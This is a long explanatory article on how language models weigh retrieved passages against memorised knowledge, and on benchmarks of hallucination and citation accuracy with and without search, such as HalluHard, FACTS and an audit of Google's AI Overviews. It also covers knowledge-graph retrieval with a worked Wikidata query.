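The feed-forward layers supplied stored information, but attention heads carried both the memorised answer and the answer from the context to the point where one was selected. The common shorthand that attention handles context and feed-forward layers handle memory is therefore too simple.

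Jin, Cao and colleagues could shift whether a model answered from memory or from the retrieved passage by removing certain attention heads. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers that came from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share that came from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is strong evidence that these heads help decide the answer, at least for one-word facts in models that are several generations old. The method does not identify which answer is true, so an engineer still has to choose which heads to remove.

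*ReDeEP* (2024) applied a similar analysis to fabrication in RAG systems. When a model fabricated, its copying heads used the retrieved text less accurately, and certain feed-forward layers added more stored information, than when it could have given the true answer from memory. The paper proposes strengthening those heads and weakening those layers while the model writes. On this account, a model can fabricate even when given the right passage, because stored information outweighs it.

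In later work, *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested the feed-forward route directly by studying systems that turn each document into a small set of extra weights. In one version, the model writes paraphrases of the document and questions about it, and an algorithm trains the extra weights on this text. When someone asks a question, the system adds the weights for the retrieved documents to the model's feed-forward layers, so the prompt can contain only the question.

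Models were much worse at combining facts from several documents with the extra weights alone than with the text. Using both worked best, and also made models follow the documents more closely when these contradicted what they had memorised. Tang and colleagues conclude that the extra weights give high-level guidance while the text supplies the details. They also found that earlier studies had overstated how well the weights-only method worked, because the scoring favoured short answers; one correct but wordy answer scored 0.33 out of 1.

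### Familiar names

Often the model has memorised no answer that could conflict with the retrieved passage. It should then rely on the passage, or abstain if the passage doesn't help. To do this, it needs some signal that it lacks the fact.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features, few of them active at once. Some features responded to whether the model could recall facts about a particular athlete or film. Changing these features changed whether a chat model refused to answer, so the model uses them. They also disrupted the later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the last token. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, before it became a chat model, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing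 mechanism.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can happen even when the model hasn't memorised the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write.

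A retrieved passage might cause the same mistake. If it gives many details about an obscure footballer but not his birthday, the network might register the name as familiar and produce a date. This could explain why Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given documents, though other explanations are possible. A direct test would measure the familiarity features for an invented name before and after adding passages about it.

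### Turning up the passage

Engineers can also shift the balance without touching the inside of the network. Before the software picks a token, the model gives each candidate a score, called a *logit*, and a higher score means a higher probability. Context-aware decoding, a method from 2023, runs the model with the passage and again without it, then combines the scores:

final score = (1 + α) · logit(y|c,x) − α · logit(y|x)

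Here x is the question, c is the passage, y is a candidate answer, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives these (made-up) scores for the capital of Burundi:

| Candidate | With the passage | Without it | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitega (in the passage) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Bujumbura (in memory) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.8 |

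With ordinary decoding, Bujumbura still scores slightly higher than Gitega, even with the passage in the prompt. Context-aware decoding reverses the result. It takes each candidate's score with the passage and adds half the change the passage caused. The passage raised Gitega's score by 2.0 and lowered Bujumbura's by 0.8, so Gitega gains another 1.0 and Bujumbura loses another 0.4. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of Gitega would rise from 45% to 77%.

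If Rome replaces Gitega and Paris replaces Bujumbura, the arithmetic is the same, and the false answer wins by 3.0 to 1.8. The formula does not depend on whether the passage is true, so it amplifies a false passage as much as a correct one.

The method may not even make models follow their passages reliably. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested it with three models on five sets of questions that reward answers taken from the passage. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the method did worse than just giving the model the passage. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B's exact matches fell from 49.0% to 38.1%. These results are not conclusive, because the paper was promoting a rival method and different settings might have helped. A variant called AdaCAD, which adjusts the strength to the size of the conflict, beat the original in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but it also often did worse than the plain passage.

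### Reading the conflict from inside

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes a rival method, ProbeRAG, which looks for conflicts in the model's activations. It uses a probe trained on pairs of statements, one matching what a model had memorised and one edited to contradict it. The probe's accuracy was 97–98% on new pairs from the same collection and fell to 80–89% on statements from three other benchmarks.

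An edited fact is usually false as well as unfamiliar, so the probe may detect statements that the model represents as false, which is close to detecting a conflict but not identical. Under either interpretation, the probe would not test whether a statement is true. If a model has memorised Bujumbura as the capital of Burundi, a correct article naming Gitega should trigger the probe just as a false page about Rome would.

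ProbeRAG uses the probe to make the model follow the passage. It splits the retrieved text into single statements, discards any that look irrelevant, tags those the probe marks as conflicting, and uses a model fine-tuned to attend more to tagged text. On ConFiQA, a benchmark whose passages contain altered facts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer to 91.7% of single-fact questions, up from 49.0%.

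The probe contributed little to that gain, since a version without it still reached 86.4%. It mattered more on FaithEval, where the conflicts lie in chains of reasoning. The full system scored 64.4% there, while the version without the probe scored 47.6%, below the 53.1% the model scored with the plain passages. Performance peaked when fine-tuning mildly increased the model's attention to conflicting text, and declined at stronger settings.

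*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the feed-forward layers instead. It attaches a small gate to each layer, which multiplies the layer's output by a number between 0 and 2. Every gate starts at 1, so the model is unchanged at first. Reinforcement learning then trains the gates so that the model's answers match the reference answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each gate's value depends on the current activations, so it can turn stored information down for one question and up for another. Li and colleagues let the gates turn it up because the retrieved text may lack something the model has memorised.

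On six sets of questions, the gates raised the average F1 score of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 67.0, but that of the larger Qwen3-8B only from 75.1 to 75.9. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

Part of the small model's improvement came from formatting answers correctly rather than from stored knowledge. On three of the sets, gates trained only to put answers in the required format raised the average from about 60 to 65, and rewarding correct answers as well raised it to 69. The gates did little harm to the small model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

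SPARK also improved both models' results on ConFiQA, but Qwen3-8B matched the expected answer on only 28.6% of single-fact questions, up from 27.2%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports 64.2% for the same model on that part of the benchmark with no special method. The two papers probably used different prompts or test questions, and the 37-point gap between their baselines is far larger than SPARK's 1.4-point gain.

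The internal measurements from *SPARK* fit poorly with the earlier account of where stored knowledge acts. Li and colleagues found that the activity of 61.7% of neurons in the late feed-forward layers of Qwen3-1.7B depended on whether the memory or the passage was right, against 0.8% in the early ones. The trained gates made their largest changes in layers with many such neurons. Tang and colleagues likewise found that document weights mainly affected deeper layers. In GPT-2 XL, however, Jin, Cao and colleagues found that disabling late feed-forward layers hardly changed the answer. The models are very different, and a neuron can respond to a conflict without helping to resolve it, so it is still unsettled where stored knowledge acts.

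### When retrieval lowers accuracy

In the examples so far, the retrieved text contained an answer. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured what happens when it doesn't, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that runs on an ordinary laptop. For each question, Fasolino gave the model three retrieved passages and instructed it to answer only from them or reply that there was not enough information. Each condition had 147 runs.

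| What the model received | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model scored about six points higher without retrieval. With retrieval, it got questions wrong when the search returned irrelevant passages, and it never answered from memory in those cases. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team, the San Francisco 49ers, when it had no passages, but said it did not have enough information when it was given retrieved ones.

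Fasolino points out that the conditions are not strictly comparable, because a model without passages can't follow an instruction to answer only from them. In the closed-book runs, it was told to use its own knowledge. The zero therefore mostly measures how strictly the model followed its instructions. By the standard of groundedness, the model was right to abstain when the passages were irrelevant. Lewis and colleagues' system, which had no instruction to use only the passages, sometimes answered from memory when the search didn't find the answer.

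The sample was also small, with 37 distinct questions, nearly all about famous people and places that the model had memorised. The results of retrieval are very different for questions that depend on a particular text. The questions in SQuAD, for example, were written about specific Wikipedia paragraphs. In another study, described below, Qwen2.5-14B answered 31.2% of SQuAD questions without context and 94.2% with it.

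Fasolino also altered names, numbers or the word "not" in the retrieved passages. Of the questions that the model had answered correctly with clean passages, it no longer answered 35.7% correctly when one passage was altered, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. (These figures replace those in an earlier version of the study, whose supposedly clean baseline included an altered passage.) With three altered passages, the model abstained in 62.9% of runs and repeated an altered detail in 15.2%. Sometimes it did both, quoting the false detail and then saying that the context was insufficient, so an abstention does not show that the model detected a problem with its sources.

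### Follow the passage or judge it?

Some researchers want models to follow retrieved text even when it contradicts their memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 training examples for this purpose. To make each one, software replaces the answer in a question's passage with another name or number of the same type and marks the replacement as correct. In one example, the altered passage says the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes to Kiyomori rather than to Bernadette Soubirous. The dataset relies on such conflicts because, when a passage agrees with the model's memory, a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model used.

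This training is sensible for a system that answers questions about contracts or company policies, where the user wants to know what the document states, but risky for one that searches the open web. Some of the altered passages are absurd, such as one that places a birth in "Amritsar, Illinois". A model rewarded for accepting such passages learns to ignore details that would make a careful reader suspicious.

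The other approach is to let the model decide case by case whether to trust the passage or its memory. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three extra signals: whether the passage is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer unaided. Compared with prompting alone, the signals made models 21.4 points better at using good passages to fill gaps in their knowledge, and misleading passages overrode correct memories 29.3 points less often. However, the consistency signal compares the passage with the question, and a question like "What is the capital of France?" asserts nothing that a passage could contradict, so it is hard to see how that signal alone would expose the page about Rome.

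Telling a model to be sceptical is not enough to keep false passages from misleading it. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B questions with passages in which a wrong answer replaced the right one. They warned the model in the prompt that the context might be misleading and told it to put factual accuracy first. The model answered 91.5% of these questions correctly with no passage, but 42.0% with the false one.

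Their remedy, Intent-Guided Decoding, resembles context-aware decoding with an α that can become negative. With α at −0.5, the scores in the earlier example become 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0 for Rome and 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.6 for Paris, so the model gives the memorised answer, Paris. The system intervenes when the model's predictions with and without the passage differ. It decides whether to favour the passage or memory based on the user's instructions and how confident each prediction is. If several attempts without the passage agree on an answer and the model rates it much higher than the passage's answer, the system uses the memorised answer outright.

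On the swapped passages, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 42.0% to 77.0%. When the instructions were to follow the passage strictly, it raised the share of answers that did so from 63.0% to 81.0%. But on SQuAD, where the passages were right, accuracy under the sceptical instructions fell from 94.2% to 87.8%. Tests with swapped answers also favour relying on memory, because the passage is always wrong. None of the six question sets isolates the Burundi case, in which the model is confident in a memorised answer that is out of date.

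No fixed rule for choosing between retrieved text and memory suits every question. Suppose passages are right 95% of the time, the model's memory of African capitals is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one is right, the odds are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.80 × 0.05, or about 5 to 1, in favour of the passage. If the model's memory of the capital of France is right 99.9% of the time, the same calculation gives odds of about 50 to 1 in favour of memory. A system that judges its sources therefore needs good estimates of how accurate the passages and the model's memory are, but the overconfidence that Kalai and colleagues measured makes a model's own estimate of its memory suspect.

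The dispute partly comes from treating groundedness and factuality as one goal. If a retrieved page wrongly gives Rome as the capital of France, a one-word answer can't both match the page and be true, but a longer answer can report the page's claim and add that the capital is Paris. Ye and colleagues mention earlier methods that similarly give the user a separate answer from each source. The user then has to decide which answer is right, which is much harder for a drug dose than for the capital of France.

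## What search and citations do to measured accuracy

The most direct way to measure the effect of search is to ask a model the same questions with search on and off. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, did this with two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking. It also required the models to cite sources for their factual claims, which exposes citations that don't support the claims attached to them, a fault that short-answer tests miss.

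### The same questions with and without search

HalluHard has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Each one starts a three-turn conversation with two follow-up questions. The model's earlier answers stay in its context, so it can build on its own mistakes.

Long answers like these have no answer key. For the three subjects other than coding, the researchers used 100 opening questions each and picked five claims at random from every answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. Picking a fixed number keeps a model from scoring better just by writing less. An automated judge built on GPT-5-mini then searched for each cited source, opened it (including PDFs) and checked whether it supported the claim. For coding, the judge read each whole response and flagged it if any installation step, import or function call was made up.

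The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about content. If its mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a measured failure rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%, and a measured rate of 84% to a true rate of about 95%. The judge's mistakes would therefore make search look somewhat less useful than it is.

The table gives the percentage of claims (or, for coding, of whole responses) that the judge counted as hallucinated.

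| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Adding search to GPT-5.2-thinking lowered its average by almost 16 points, more than the 11-point drop from GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking without search.

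The averages combine two different measures, though. Research answers are scored claim by claim, but a single wrong function call fails a whole coding response. Opus 4.5 with search has nearly the same figure for both. If one wrong claim had been enough to fail a research answer, about 83% of those answers would have failed, assuming the judge checked five claims in each and claims failed independently.

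Two of the rates rose with search, for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on coding. Both rises are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that search did not measurably help in these two cases. Even if every claim were independent, chance could produce a difference of about 3 points on legal cases and 5 on coding, and the real margins are wider because claims from the same answer tend to fail together.

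On legal cases, GPT-5.2 gained more from reasoning than from search. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. The high-effort version without search did better than the default version with search. More reasoning does not help every model, since Opus 4.5 stayed between 44% and 47% at every level of effort.

Web search may miss court decisions held in subscription databases, but tools with direct access to those databases still hallucinate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve text from the companies' own collections. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 did. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that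 did not support it, so these rates combine false answers with true ones that had bad citations. The tests date from 2024, and the tools have changed since then.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can fail in two ways. Suppose a model writes that a drug cut strokes by 30% in a 2019 trial, and cites a paper. If the paper doesn't exist, or the model has misidentified it, the citation is a *reference failure*. If the paper exists but reports on heart attacks instead of strokes, the citation is a *content-grounding failure*.

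HalluHard counts reference failures and content-grounding failures separately for research questions. With search, reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content-grounding failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

These categories overlap almost completely, because a nonexistent paper can't support a claim. Assuming a claim counts as hallucinated if it fails in either way, subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate in the first table leaves the claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it. The next table shows the results.

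| Research questions | Source doesn't exist or is misidentified | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, search nearly doubled the share of supported claims, but hardly changed the share that cited a real source that didn't support them. Search gave the model real papers to cite, but about half of the claims it attached to them were unsupported, compared with about a quarter for Opus 4.5 with search.

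The errors that remain with search are also harder for a reader to catch. Looking up whether a cited paper exists takes seconds, and that check would have exposed 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failed claims when the model had no search, but only 12% when it did. Finding the rest would have meant reading the papers. For Opus 4.5, the share drops from 46% to 24%.

The researchers suggest that models do better with references than with contents because many web pages repeat a paper's title, while the details of its methods and results may appear only in the full text. They see the same pattern in code, where models made up function calls more often than they made up packages to install or import. Many web pages mention a library's name, but only one may describe exactly how a particular function behaves.

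Search should fix this by letting the model read the full text, but the tested models, unlike the judge, couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Some of the remaining failures therefore come from a missing tool, though a model could still have limited its claims to what it had read.

Claude Opus 4.5 also cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. The researchers think this probably explains the difference in content-grounding failures. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and to match with a claim, so Claude's lower failure rate may partly reflect easier sources rather than more careful reading. Someone reviewing the scientific literature would usually want the paper itself. A fair comparison would give both models the same documents and a way to read PDFs.

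### Unsupported is not the same as false

Opus 4.5's 84% failure rate on research questions without search may overstate how much of what it wrote about research was false. The models had to cite sources even without a search tool, so they had to recall references from memory. If a model described a finding correctly but cited the wrong paper, the judge would count the claim as hallucinated because the cited material didn't support it.

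Search can therefore lower the rate without making any statement truer, by replacing a misremembered reference with a correct one. HalluHard's results show that search greatly improves groundedness on research and medical questions. Factuality probably improves somewhat too, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. For someone who needs only a correct fact, such as the recommended dose of a vitamin, these rates probably overstate the risk of error by an unknown amount.

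Hallucination rates also change over the course of a conversation, which a test with a single question would miss. On the tasks that required citations, the rate rose from one turn to the next, and 3–20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell. The researchers attribute this to requests that became narrower, from building a whole program to fixing one function.

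The researchers also wrote 350 short questions to compare how models respond to invented and obscure items. Some were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but little-known ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to give wrong answers about the real ones, perhaps because the training data contained just enough about them to encourage a guess. This fits the evidence that familiar names can stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from abstaining.

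Asking a chatbot about a made-up paper is therefore a poor test of whether it fabricates citations. A chatbot can pass it and still misreport a real paper that few people have read.

### Why short-answer tests look almost solved

Results on short factual questions are much better. Leading models with search have little room left to improve on SimpleQA, and Pham and colleagues designed SealQA in contrast to it.

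The way OpenAI built SimpleQA explains much of this. Its question writers looked for facts that the company's models of the time often got wrong. Each question also needed one indisputable answer, which a second person had to reach independently. These rules make the questions hard to answer from memory but answerable by someone with a web browser. Once a model can search, it mostly has to find the right page and copy a name or a date. SealQA's questions leave much more room for error because the search results for them conflict or don't help.

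Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on four benchmarks. The closed-book benchmark, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions on subjects that many users ask about. The researchers picked the least common of those subjects and kept questions that were difficult for a group of open-source models. Every answer had to appear in Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' training data. FACTS Search gives models a search tool and a different set of questions. FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and requires a long answer based on it.

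| Model | Closed-book | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |

Opus 4.5 scores 43 points higher in the second column than in the first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores almost the same in both, but these differences don't measure the effect of search because the columns use different questions. Other models had already failed the closed-book questions, so that set would probably produce lower scores than an ordinary one even if search made no difference. Accuracy scores also count an abstention as a wrong answer, so Opus 4.5's 30.6% doesn't show how many false claims it made.

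Comparisons between models within a column are valid, and they suggest that stored knowledge matters less once a model can search. Closed-book scores across the 15 models range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while search scores range only from 60.0% to 83.8%. GPT-5 mini had almost the lowest closed-book score, 47 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored 4 points higher than Gemini on the search questions.

Finding a short answer and keeping to a document also seem to be different skills. The model o3 was among the best at search but had the second-lowest grounding score, 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score and ranked thirteenth of 15 on search. A buyer who chose a model by its short-answer accuracy could get one that writes poorly grounded reports. Even the model with the best grounding score failed on about a quarter of its responses, although it was given the document and didn't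 need to search.

Google's models take the top two places in the overall ranking, which deserves some caution because Google designed the benchmark and owns Kaggle, which runs the evaluations. Cheng and colleagues keep some of the questions private to limit tuning to the benchmark.

### Developers' own figures

AI companies publish much lower hallucination rates than HalluHard does. OpenAI gave five of its 2025 models, including GPT-5-thinking and o3, access to browsing and tested them on three sets of prompts that call for long answers. All the rates were between 0.6% and 5.7%. The later GPT-5.2-thinking had a rate of 38.2% on HalluHard with search.

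Both can be accurate, because the tests measure different things. Two of OpenAI's three sets come from LongFact and contain questions about concepts and objects. The third is FActScore, which contains requests for biographies. Much of that material is easy to find on ordinary web pages. HalluHard consists mainly of specialised questions, and the evidence for them may be deep in a court ruling or a PDF.

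The benchmarks also define success differently. FActScore splits a biography into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia, whatever source the model relied on. A true claim with a bad citation would pass that check but fail HalluHard's, because HalluHard measures groundedness, while FActScore and LongFact come closer to measuring factuality. A company can therefore honestly report that its model rarely makes false statements about well-documented subjects, even when many of the model's citations on specialised subjects don't support its claims.

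OpenAI's newest figures are less settled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the company changed several benchmark results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it on 3 September. The announcement gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and briefly as 2%. It gave the rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as 12.2% and then 9.4%. Depending on which figures are compared, Astra's rate was between a sixth and nearly half of Sol's.

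Corrections to a hurried announcement may be innocent, but a change of a few points matters a lot when the rates are this low. Outsiders can't check a figure without knowing the questions, the grading method and the browsing setting. A company could show what search contributes by publishing results on the same questions with browsing on and off, as HalluHard did.

### Citations in everyday use

Most people encounter AI answers with citations in a search engine. Jacob Montgomery, Umar Iqbal and Haofei Xu audited Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews, according to the news service of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2026). They ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches, but for nearly 65% of those phrased as questions.

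The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 verifiable claims and compared each with the pages Google cited for it. About 89% had clear or broad support. Another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could collect, and 4% contradicted that text.

The researchers regard the combined 11% as an upper limit on unsupported claims. Their software could not fully capture forum posts or YouTube videos, so it may have missed some support. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, may also have changed after Google wrote the overview but before the researchers saved them.

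Every claim was supported in 41.9% of the overviews. With about 13 claims per overview, an 11% failure rate spread at random would leave about 22% fully supported. So either the failures are concentrated in some overviews, or many overviews are short and have few claims that could fail. If the failures are concentrated, a reader who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to distrust the rest of that overview.

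WashU calls the 11% an "error rate", but the audit measured how many claims lacked support, not how many were false.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two rates could be. If half of the unsupported claims are false, they make up 5.5% of all claims. If 2% of the supported claims are also false because their sources are wrong, about 7% of all claims are false. If 10% of the supported claims are false, the total is about 14%. The 11% is an upper limit on only one kind of failure, so the share of false claims can exceed it.

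Sites cited in the overviews had higher average credibility scores than sites in the ordinary first-page results for the same searches, and the overviews relied less on content posted by users. This makes the lower of the two totals more plausible. However, an overview can still misstate a credible source, and at least some of the contradictions suggest that this happened.

Fact checkers can judge answers against the evidence instead of against the answers' own citations. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

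Many of the answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots repeatedly made less conspicuous mistakes by presenting outdated rules or figures as current and by giving a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

A citation check could easily miss an answer that is out of date or wrong for the user's part of the UK, because the cited page may still support it. For example, prescriptions carry a charge in England but are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot could tell someone in Glasgow about the charge and cite an official page for England that supports its words exactly. An old government page could likewise support an out-of-date benefit rate.

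Full Fact also found that some answers changed over time, and in one case a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The team saw this only because it repeated its questions, so someone who asks once can't tell whether the answer would have been different the day before. The test is evidence of the kinds of error that remain, but 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate, and the charity chose them for their public importance rather than as a sample of what people ask.

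## Databases, knowledge graphs and formal checkers

Databases, programs and formal checkers return an exact answer or verdict, whereas a language model has to find the answer in a retrieved passage itself. These tools only accept input in a formal language, so the model has to translate the user's question into that language and then put the result into words.

### What each tool guarantees

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What is guaranteed |
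|---|---|---|---|
| Database | A query in a language such as SQL | The matching rows, or a count or total | The result is what the query specifies, given the stored data |
| Knowledge graph | A starting item and a chain of relations | The items at the end of the chain | The graph contains that chain |
| Code interpreter | A program | The program's output | The program computes that output |
| Rule checker | Formal rules, facts and a claim | "Follows", "contradicts" or "neither" | The verdict is right for the rules and facts as encoded |
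| Proof assistant | A formal statement and a proof | Acceptance or an error | The statement follows from the formal premises |

None of these guarantees covers the translation. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot how many customers the shop had in March, and the database holds these orders:

| Customer | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amal | 3 March | Shipped |
| Amal | 9 March | Shipped |
| Bruno | 20 March | Cancelled |
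| Chen | 2 April | Shipped |

A query that counts the March rows returns 3. One that counts distinct names returns 2, and one that also leaves out cancelled orders returns 1. The database runs all three correctly, but the owner wanted only one of those numbers. Missing data causes a different problem. If the complaints table has no entry for Chen, either Chen never complained or nobody recorded the complaint, and the query returns the same result in both cases.

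Code execution can fix errors such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, since the Python expression `"DEEPSEEK".count("D")` returns 1. But the model still has to write the right expression, since `"Deepseek".count("d")` returns 0 because Python treats capital and small letters as different characters.

### One question through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so software can follow a chain of facts. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, gives every item and relation a code, such as Q937 for Einstein and P19 for "place of birth".

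*Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash, uses the question "What is the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born?" Answering it from Wikidata takes four steps.

To match the name "Albert Einstein" to an entry, the system searches Wikidata and gets a list of candidates with short descriptions, and the model picks one. This is easy for a full, famous name but harder for "Einstein" alone, which could also mean the musicologist Alfred Einstein.

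*Query writing.* The model turns the question into a chain of relations. In SPARQL, Wikidata's query language, the whole chain looks like this:

```
SELECT ?capital WHERE {
  wd:Q937   wdt:P19  ?place .
  ?place    wdt:P17  ?country .
  ?country  wdt:P36  ?capital .
}
```

The three middle lines find Einstein's place of birth, that place's country and that country's capital. If the model used "country of citizenship" instead, the query would run without an error but also return other capitals, because Einstein also became a Swiss and an American citizen.

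*Execution.* The graph leads from Ulm to Germany to Berlin. This step is exact.

When the model turns the graph's answer, "Berlin", into a sentence, it can still add a claim that the graph did not supply, such as when Einstein left Germany.

If the model got each of the three translation steps right 95% of the time, and errors in the steps were independent, the whole process would succeed about 86% of the time (0.95³), even if the graph and the execution were perfect.

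At An-Najah University in Palestine, Alsayyed and colleagues built a system that usually moves through the knowledge graph one step at a time instead of querying the whole chain at once. The model looks up an item's properties, reads the result and decides what to look up next. It writes its own SPARQL only as a last resort, and can read the item's Wikipedia article if the structured facts are not enough.

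The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80 questions with and without these tools. Three automated evaluators compared the answers with references the researchers had compiled mainly from Wikipedia.

| Evaluator | Factual without tools | Factual with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara HHEM | 38.75% | 77.5% |
| AIMon | 32.5% | 60% |
| Language model as judge | 38.75% | 75% |

All three evaluators measured a large improvement, but their estimates of the remaining errors differed. For the same answers, Vectara's evaluator gave an error rate of 22.5% and AIMon's gave 40%, because AIMon's penalised unsupported wording even when an answer was mostly right. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the graph, because the system could read Wikipedia, the main source of the reference answers, and was not compared with ordinary text retrieval.

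A fourth evaluator checked whether the retrieved material supported each answer. It found support for only 54 of the 79 answers it assessed, although the researchers had designed the system to base every part of an answer on retrieved content. The other three evaluators all accepted five of the 25 unsupported answers as factual, so those five may have been true.

Long chains caused the most errors, typically because the model missed one link. Other errors came from questions with several correct answers, such as who founded an organisation with more than one founder. Dates also caused errors. For example, Nikola Tesla was born in 1856 in Smiljan, which was then in the Austrian Empire and is now in Croatia, so the capital of "the country where Tesla was born" is Vienna or Zagreb, depending on which country the question means.

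### Graphs compared with passages

People have already entered Wikidata's facts as triples, but most companies have only documents. A graph-based system therefore has to build its own graph before it can answer questions, usually by having a language model extract triples from the text. Lookup is still exact, but it can't find facts that the model failed to extract.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared text retrieval with several graph methods under the same conditions. The study split the documents into passages of about 256 tokens, used GPT-4o mini to build the graphs, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer from what each method retrieved. Natural Questions mostly needs one fact per answer, while HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require combining facts. The last column covers the MultiHop-RAG questions that the documents can't answer, where the right response is to say so.

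| What the method retrieves | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy, %) | Unanswerable questions (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, without a graph | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 97.3 |
| Passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |
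| Related items and summaries of small groups of them | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
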